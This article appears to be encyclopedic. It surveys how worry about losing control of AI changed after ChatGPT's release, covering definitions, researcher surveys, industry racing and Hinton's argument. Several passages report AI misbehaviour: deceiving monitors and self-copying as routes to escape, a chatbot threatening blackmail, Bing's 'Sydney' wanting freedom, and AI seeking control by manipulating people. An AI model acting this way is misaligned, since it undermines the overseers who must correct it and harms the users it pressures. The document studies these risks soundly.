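# Concern about losing control of AI, and how the release of ChatGPT changed it among researchers, laboratories and the public

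## What loss of control means, and who worried about it before ChatGPT

In discussions of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A few mathematicians raised the possibility when computers were new, and for decades afterwards only a small group worried about it. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that anyone could talk to in ordinary language. Politicians, journalists and the heads of AI companies were soon discussing in public whether people could keep control of such systems. Whether the release also changed what people believed depends on how one defines loss of control and measures worry about it.

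### What the term covers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, now gives governments a common reference for defining loss of control. It describes cases where at least one general-purpose AI system (one that can do many kinds of task, as ChatGPT can) is working "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers cases where people could in principle stop a system, but doing so would be ruinous.

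Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have abilities that could defeat human oversight, such as deceiving its monitors or copying itself to other computers. It must have a tendency to use them that way. And people must have put it somewhere it can do damage, with access to money, networks or infrastructure. Most of the argument concerns the tendency. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line, and training can instil goals they did not intend. In one experiment researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, and alignment is the work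 of preventing this.

Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. Some expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rated the scenarios as weakly plausible but recommended that governments keep watching for the abilities that would make them possible.

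Loss of control differs from misuse. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is still in control of it. The two could overlap if someone deliberately instructed an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free.

Loss of control also differs from an ordinary software accident, in which a program does harm but its operators can switch it off and repair it. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail. Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its makers never lost control of it. Safety engineers use the term more broadly. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, borrow a method from safety-critical industries that treats accidents in general as failures of control, in which something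 drifts outside its safe limits and the controller does not bring it back. Loss of control in this sense happens every day, but the people whose worries changed after 2022 mostly had something larger in mind.

Extinction is only one possible result of losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* lists others, from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity, and adds that they would last indefinitely. Existential risk is a broader term that covers both extinction and an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. AI could also cause extinction without anyone losing control of it, for example if a terrorist used it to design a plague. In nearly all the surveys, the questions are about extinction or catastrophe, so the results are indirect evidence about fear of losing control.

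*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption behind all of this, that humans lose control only when an AI system escapes it. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the capacity to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough power to deal with obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals fit the overall ones. AI could break any of these without taking charge of anything. If automated systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would lose control of whether they eat, even though no machine had gained control of it.

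The argument usefully separates losing control of an AI system from losing control of what people care about, which writers on the subject often conflate without explaining how one leads to the other. It also gives a mechanism for "passively ceding control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes under loss of control. In such cases people hand over decisions bit by bit, and no system resists them. But the definition is broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control as they define it has long been possible and needs nothing close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Because old technology already satisfies this definition, it is of limited help in tracking a fear that grew after 2022. The narrower definition from the safety report works better for that purpose.

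### Four ways to measure worry

Researchers and journalists who report that people are "worried about AI" may be relying on any of four kinds of evidence.

One measure of concern is the probability a person gives when an interviewer asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction, perhaps by a given year. People in the field half-jokingly call this number p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the alarm online in September 2026 when millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely exchange such figures, often 10% or 20%. The numbers are easy to compare across groups and years, but few people have practice estimating small probabilities, and the form of the question can change the answer greatly.

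A rating question is easier to answer. The survey names a risk, and respondents rate their concern on a scale from none to extreme. But naming the risk prompts them to think of it, and they can say they are extremely concerned about many risks at once.

An open question avoids this by letting people name their own main worry. It measures salience, or how much an issue is on someone's mind without prompting. Very few people may bring up a danger themselves, even if most rate it as serious when asked about it.

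People also show concern through actions that require a sacrifice, such as resigning, delaying a profitable product or giving up shares. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026 to accuse the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", which is stronger evidence of conviction than ticking a box on a form. Inaction is much harder to interpret, because a worried employee may stay if she thinks she can do more good inside the company, or if she needs the salary.

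The four measures can give different results for the same person. A researcher might put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, name misinformation as her main worry, and never have signed an open letter. Her probability estimate would place her among the alarmed, since it is more than double the median that AI researchers gave in 2019. If asked to rate both dangers, she might well choose "substantial concern" for each. A pollster who asked only for her biggest worry would record nothing about extinction or loss of control, and a count of signatures would not include her.

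Yet she need not be confused. She encounters misinformation every week, while she thinks extinction is unlikely but would be far worse. She may have declined to sign the letter because she thought its demand was unworkable. Her views are not unusual, either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), one of the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, found both widespread concern about misinformation and substantial estimates of the probability of extinction.

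An event like the release of ChatGPT could therefore shift one measure of concern without changing the others. Months of headlines might lead people to mention AI unprompted more often without changing anyone's estimate of the danger, and a researcher might triple her estimate but continue the same work.

### The worry before November 2022

Bengio and colleagues trace the concern to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Turing raised it in a piece published after his death, in which he cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). By the 2010s a small research community had formed around the problem. The best-known statement of the problem was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Even in 2022 only a few hundred people worldwide worked on it directly.

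The small group of people who worried about losing control of AI before ChatGPT had unusual influence, because some of them founded the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, called AI his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. Founders usually justified building a technology they feared by arguing that somebody would build it anyway, so it was better for careful people to do it. Critics replied that each new laboratory sped up the race.

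Researchers at large were calmer. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in late 2019 to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. The survey asked respondents to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, which for most of them meant machines that outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The question had 373 respondents, including some recontacted from a 2016 survey. Their median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". (Separate medians need not add up to 100%.) The overall outlook had not changed significantly since 2016. The question did not mention control, so the 2%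 covers every route to disaster, including misuse.

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. These were the people closest to the technology behind ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 36% of those who took a side agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is compatible with a median of 2%, since a person who sees only a 1% chance of catastrophe can fairly call it plausible.

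Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with milder wording, so the researchers regard 36% as an underestimate of serious concern about AI's harms. Others objected to the idea that software makes "decisions" at all. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the harm technology already does to these groups, which is a different concern from losing control of a machine. The survey covered 327 people, about 5% of the field's active authors. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and Twitter users probably were overrepresented too.

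The most elaborate measurement, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated various risks and tried to change one another's minds. The institute offered money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the AI experts' figure for a catastrophe caused by AI was 12%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as any event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the 12% includes extinction. According to the institute's announcement of the results, the two groups disagreed more about AI than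 about any other risk.

After four months of paid, structured debate, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everybody else was. Since the debate changed so little, it is reasonable to ask how much a chatbot could change people's views.

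Neither figure is a very reliable measure of the danger. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a companion survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the wording to affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that. The superforecasters' better record did not settle which figure to trust either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both had underestimated how fast AI would advance.

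### What ChatGPT was

ChatGPT was a modest technical step. OpenAI built it on a language model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early in 2022. A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Without further training, it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. So OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. Human raters also ranked other replies from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then adjusted the first to produce replies that would score well. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much to develop this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had already used it in InstructGPT, which it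 offered to software developers from January 2022. That November, it released ChatGPT, a further version tuned for dialogue, to the public on a free web page with a text box.

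## The release of ChatGPT and the reaction inside OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

Several companies had already built chatbots about as capable as ChatGPT, but had kept them from the public or released them with tight limits. OpenAI's decision to let anyone use ChatGPT was more novel than the technology. Over the next few months, Google and Microsoft took risks they had avoided before, even as some of their staff grew more alarmed.

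### Release before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, but withheld the full version. The company worried that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language in massive amounts, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The danger it described was misuse rather than loss of control. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. It kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and let software developers send requests to it.

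Google held back for longer. Its engineer Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot called Meena, which the company described in a 2020 research paper. His team wanted at least a limited release like OpenAI's, but Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open it to outside researchers and later to offer a public demonstration. Unnamed colleagues told Fox Business that executives repeatedly refused. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character.AI.

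In the autumn of 2022, Google still let consumers try only a restricted version of LaMDA. Four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior Google researcher, said the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He did not think it would be responsible for Google to drive that, Fortune (2023) reported.

People who worked at Google disagree about how much concern for safety led it to hold back its chatbot. A Google spokesman pointed to the large gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020, thought it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Mustafa Suleyman, who left Google in 2022, said its executives "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". He recalled in ITPro's *LaMDA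 was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that he and others had been desperate to ship LaMDA. These explanations are compatible, because a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links and could also make Google liable if the answer did harm.

Meta released a chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone cared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying, "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe." Blenderbot changed the subject if a user mentioned religion. It still made racist comments, and Meta left it up. In November 2022 the company released Galactica, a program for summarizing science, and withdrew it after three days of criticism for inaccuracy and bias.

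By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research rather than releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, expresses a preference for an AI transition slow enough to manage, perhaps over centuries, but concludes that the company must prepare for the outcomes it expects rather than those it hopes for.

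### The launch

OpenAI began building its chatbot in early 2022, largely to improve its language models with constant feedback from conversations. The first outside testers were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build specialist chatbots for professionals, but lacked the right data. In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn (2023) that releasing the general chatbot was almost a last resort and that he had doubted it would work. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes, in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

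OpenAI seems to have hurried ChatGPT's release for fear of a rival. In November 2023 the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours had spread inside OpenAI of a chatbot under development at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. An account from three years after the launch, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, also says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, hoped to beat a competitor to market, and that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product. If these accounts are right, OpenAI was trying to get ahead of a chatbot that Anthropic was deliberately holding back. Kahn mentions a more cynical explanation, that OpenAI was raising money at the time.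 The company called the timing a coincidence.

OpenAI's leaders told staff to describe the release as a "low-key research preview", not a product launch. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had happened, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Willison (2023). Members of OpenAI's board later complained that nobody had told them in advance. One unnamed employee described a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users after five days.

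Three months after the release, people who built ChatGPT spoke on the record in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available to developers. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, described some extra testing, in which everyone at OpenAI "sat down and tried to break the model", outside groups did the same, and trusted users had early access. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the biggest concern was that the model made things up. OpenAI's limited tests suggested it did this a little less than earlier models, so OpenAI went ahead with the release.

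They were speaking for their employer about a very successful product, so they had reason to make the preparations sound adequate. But their account does not contradict the anonymous one, because a small team could have tested the chatbot while safety staff elsewhere in the company missed its launch. In both accounts, the scale of its success surprised OpenAI. Leike said of its popularity, "honestly, we don't understand."

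The builders told Heaven about false statements, political bias and users who tricked the program into ignoring its rules. None said they had worried about losing control of ChatGPT, which was reasonable, since it could do little except write text. Altman's fears concerned later systems. They predated ChatGPT and did not stop him from releasing it. Six weeks after the launch, he told an audience in San Francisco that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", much as he had written in 2015.

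### Google's code red

Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Pichai later denied issuing the alert himself. But the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their executive posts in 2019, came back for emergency meetings about ChatGPT, according to the encyclopedia entry *Google Gemini*.

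In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned a "Green Lane" to push the staff who checked AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Google would also give development teams ways to carry out their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. The presentation is among the best evidence of the shift because it is a company document. Altman remarked on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful.

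Google's reviewers soon came under pressure too. Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible innovation group, told them in December that some compromises might be necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scored each product's readiness in several areas. Child safety still needed 100%, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents.

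The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reports that the paper's journalists reviewed a recording of Gennai telling her staff about a meeting with Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. She said Walker had told research and safety executives that AI was the company's priority, and she summed up his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." The recording is good evidence of what Gennai said, though her account of Walker's words is second-hand.

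Google responded to ChatGPT with Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA's technology. Employees who tested it complained that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba diving tips could kill. One called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots of the internal discussion. In February an employee posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

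In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard. Two unnamed people told The New York Times that Gennai removed this recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She said that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added more risks to the document. A group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch, and Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

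Managers told people working on Bard that they needed to move at "Bard speed". Unnamed staff told Victor, for *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, that a legal review could start and finish in a day and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter took a week. Some found this invigorating. Nemade saw positive changes from the code red, and another employee thought the company's new rules for Bard were "reasonably clear and relatively robust".

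Google also became more secretive. For years Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, had run his department rather like a university, and his researchers had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. At a meeting in February 2023, he told them they could now share their work only after Google had turned it into products. He explained that OpenAI had been keeping up by reading Google's papers. The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* attributes this account of the meeting to two unnamed people who knew what he had said. A former researcher told the newspaper that getting approval to publish could take repeated, intense reviews by senior staff.

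It is hard to say whether this secrecy made AI safer. It can slow competitors who would otherwise copy a method, which people who want slower AI progress might welcome, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find problems. Some employees feared that Google would use the rules to suppress embarrassing research, as they thought it had in 2020, when it objected to a paper Gebru had co-written on the dangers of large language models. Dean's stated reason for the rules was competition. Three years later, in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI division, said that commercial pressure still kept laboratories from sharing some of their work, which he called a shame but understandable.

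### Meta

There is less evidence about Meta. One unnamed employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that colleagues had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. The existing process required staff to answer questions about how people might misinterpret their work, and public relations staff also reviewed some projects. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, said publicly that the company wanted efficient reviews but that its priority was to make the right decisions. Employees' frustration and their requests for faster approval do not prove that executives lowered any standard.

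Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google cut staff from their responsible-AI teams around this time, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2023) summarizes. But technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year, so it is unclear how many of the responsible-AI cuts were due to ChatGPT.

Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* quotes LeCun calling ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary." Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) describes how, within a year, Meta had built its AI strategy around giving its models away, hoping to stop a rival from controlling the technology. Giving models away may have mattered more for control of AI than the speed of reviews, because a company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

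### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw a preview of OpenAI's newest model and pushed every product team to adopt AI. By then Microsoft's ethicists had written several documents warning that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. In October, a month before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, according to four people familiar with the team.

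In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT's. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a long exchange in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to be free, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft called Bing a work in progress and limited the length of chats to make aggressive or creepy replies less likely.

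Microsoft never lost control of Bing, although the conversations sounded like stories about machines turning on their makers. A shorter limit on conversations removed much of the problem. The episode is better evidence that a large company would release a system to the public after failing to predict its behaviour.

A month later Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, told colleagues in an email seen by The New York Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about problems they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that sometimes the difference is a matter of weeks. The email was one executive's view, not company policy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that the company's commitment to responsible AI was "steadfast".

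In mid-March Microsoft laid off what remained of the ethics team, whose members had been joining daily meetings about Bing. After the launch they had recorded concerns that users would rely too much on the chatbot or mistake it for a human. Crampton said that hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft had begun breaking up the team in October, so ChatGPT cannot have been the original reason.

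### GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. It had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, before ChatGPT existed, and had tested it for more than six months. In some respects this was the most careful release so far. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document, reports that an outside group called the Alignment Research Center tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found that they could not do so effectively. These tests addressed loss of control directly, unlike those that ChatGPT's builders described.

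The same document also says that OpenAI had asked forecasters how the release might speed up competition between laboratories. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI released the model without that delay, and its technical report left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, citing both competition and safety. Eight days later, an open letter known as the pause letter called for a halt to the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4.

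Anthropic opened Claude to customers on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. In an October 2023 paper, Helen Toner, a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors praised Anthropic's earlier delay in releasing Claude for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, because the company gave up the chance to be first, but it did not calm the competition. If rumours about Claude did push OpenAI to release ChatGPT, OpenAI either did not know that Anthropic was holding back or did not expect it to last.

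### More alarm, less caution

Some people in these companies became more worried. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who studied the security and privacy of large models at Google, resigned in February 2023. He told The New York Times that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits and objected to "premature deployment" and "research censorship". Geoffrey Hinton, a more famous Google researcher, left that spring to warn about AI escaping human control.

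Hinton was unusual in this. The fears that Google's and Microsoft's reviewers put in writing were mostly about false information, harassment, bias and users becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. They are little evidence of whether employees had come to think extinction or loss of control more likely. How managers responded to them is still relevant, because reviewers worried about loss of control would have had to work through the same managers. Unnamed ethics staff at Google told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile.

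Google's executives grew more willing to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. They had long avoided the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, partly because it was associated with existential risk. By May 2023 Pichai and others were using the term in public. Bloomberg observed that when Google's managers discussed ethics publicly, they tended to talk more about a hypothetical technology that nobody could control than about harms their products might already cause. Some critics called this marketing. But Pichai could have been sincere and still approved Bard, much as Altman released ChatGPT despite fearing catastrophe.

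Defenders of faster release deny that it was reckless. Leike told Heaven that it is very hard to anticipate a system's real safety problems before people use it, so OpenAI relied on monitoring what users did and reacting. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's builders, expected this cycle of release and repair to produce the most aligned technology. The argument was fairly strong for ChatGPT, because users quickly found ways around its rules and OpenAI added these to the data it used to train and test later models. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a company that learns of the problem only after release may be unable to correct it.

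### Did ChatGPT start the race?

The argument that ChatGPT's release made the companies less cautious rests largely on timing. Google refused to release LaMDA for years, then changed its policy within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Fifteen current and former employees of Google and Microsoft told The New York Times that the chatbot's surprising success had made their companies more willing to take risks. Dean introduced his rule on publishing less than three months after the launch and named OpenAI as the reason.

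But laboratories had been competing since long before ChatGPT. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would monopolize AGI after buying DeepMind, as Kahn recounts. Researchers had been leaving Google to start chatbot companies since at least 2021. Microsoft was working on a chatbot months before ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 already existed. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably still have put a chatbot into Bing in 2023, which would have directly threatened Google's search business.

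Google's leaders now emphasize how far along they were before ChatGPT's release. In The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), Pichai says that Google had similar systems but delayed them because they were not reliable enough. He has an obvious reason to say this, because OpenAI released its product first. But accounts from the time support his claim that Google had the technology, including those of Nemade and of Suleyman, who had wanted Google to release LaMDA and later joined Microsoft.

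ChatGPT did much to start a race to release powerful AI, which companies were already racing to build. Before its release, they had reason to think that the public would reject a chatbot that made things up, as critics had condemned Galactica for doing two weeks earlier. Millions of people then happily used ChatGPT even though it made things up. Much of the caution among OpenAI's competitors had depended on the belief that people would not want such a flawed product, and ChatGPT's success showed them that demand for one was enormous.

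Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, gave a similar explanation in April 2026. (*Google doesn't need the LLM crown* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he stepped down that August.) He told the video journalist Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that the leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems at the time", and that their builders knew the flaws so well that they failed to see how useful people would find the systems. He said everyone was now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", intensified by rivalry between the United States and China.

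Demis Hassabis had once imagined that the best scientists would work together on the last stages of AGI, somewhat as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would make sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, people would have benefited from specialized systems like AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT ‘launch’ in November 2022* reports that he had made the same point to The Guardian in August 2025, saying he would have left AI "in the lab for longer".

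Hassabis thought the change had benefits as well as drawbacks. He told Abram that progress was faster and that the public could use AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories had. He thought it better for society to get used to AI gradually than to meet AGI all at once. He also accepted part of OpenAI's argument for early release, that no company can fully understand its systems until millions of people have tried them. But he still worried about keeping more autonomous systems within their instructions, which he called "an incredibly hard technical challenge".

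The history he would have preferred cannot be tested, and it would have left DeepMind in a very strong position. He also took part in the race. When ChatGPT was released before Google's own chatbot, his response was "This is war", Fortune (2026) reports. In the same article he describes a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" matters far more than the commercial contest.

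## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks that ChatGPT depends on. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning that such systems might escape human control, and LeCun was telling audiences they were wrong. All three had followed the same research for decades and seen the same chatbots. Hinton and Bengio had known the argument for worrying since long before ChatGPT, and in 2023 they mainly changed their view of how soon it would apply.

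### Hinton's argument

Hinton explained his reasoning at a conference in early May 2023, two days after The New York Times reported that he was leaving Google. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes the talk.

The argument begins with hardware. A neural network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. Any number of computers can run the same weights and get the same results. A company can therefore train a thousand copies of a model on different material, combine the changes to their weights, and load the result into every copy. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said. People cannot share knowledge this way, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head, so someone who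 understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly, in words.

Bengio later compared the speeds at which people and computers can share information. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so reading out a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take roughly 13,000 years, while a fast network link can copy it in minutes. This somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, since few of those bits correspond to anything a person would want to explain. Hinton's remark also applies more to training than to use, since the copies of ChatGPT that people were using in 2023 did not immediately share what users told them with one another.

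Hinton's next premise was that these models hold more knowledge in fewer connections than a brain does. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The models of 2023 had far fewer, yet Hinton said they held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. A model with one trillion connections would therefore store 100,000 times as much per connection. He suspected that back-propagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight, might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses. Time reported in a profile of Hinton that AI systems could match the brain's number of connections in less than five years.

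The figure of "a thousand times" was an impression, not a measurement. It covers the sort of knowledge people write down and leaves out skills such as walking or telling that a friend is upset. The models had also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, so the brain still learned far more from each example. But the premise does not depend on an exact figure. Hinton had long assumed that computer models were weaker than brains and would improve by becoming more like them, and he no longer believed this.

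These two premises suggest that AI will become more intelligent than people, but not that it will harm them. Hinton's argument for harm was about goals. AI has no innate wish to survive or find food, he said, but sooner or later someone will let it set its own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards whatever it is trying to do. It would soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other aim. A system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be good at manipulating people, so it could persuade them to operate machinery instead of having to do so itself.

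Finally, Hinton argued that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. This premise has the weakest evidence, because the known cases are all animals and people, and in none of them did the less intelligent party design the more intelligent one. Designers might find it easier to keep control, but developers do not fully choose the goals of the systems they train, as the example of the game-playing agent that ignored its coin shows.

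Hinton admitted he had no solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. His one hopeful point was that a takeover would be equally bad for everyone, which gave rivals a reason to cooperate.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* attributes the change to PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and to his realization that neural networks are much better than people at sharing information.

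Google announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, but did not let the public use it. Hinton therefore knew about one of the systems that alarmed him most through his job at Google. ChatGPT and GPT-4 added to his alarm, and in his May talk he cited the beginnings of common-sense reasoning in GPT-4.

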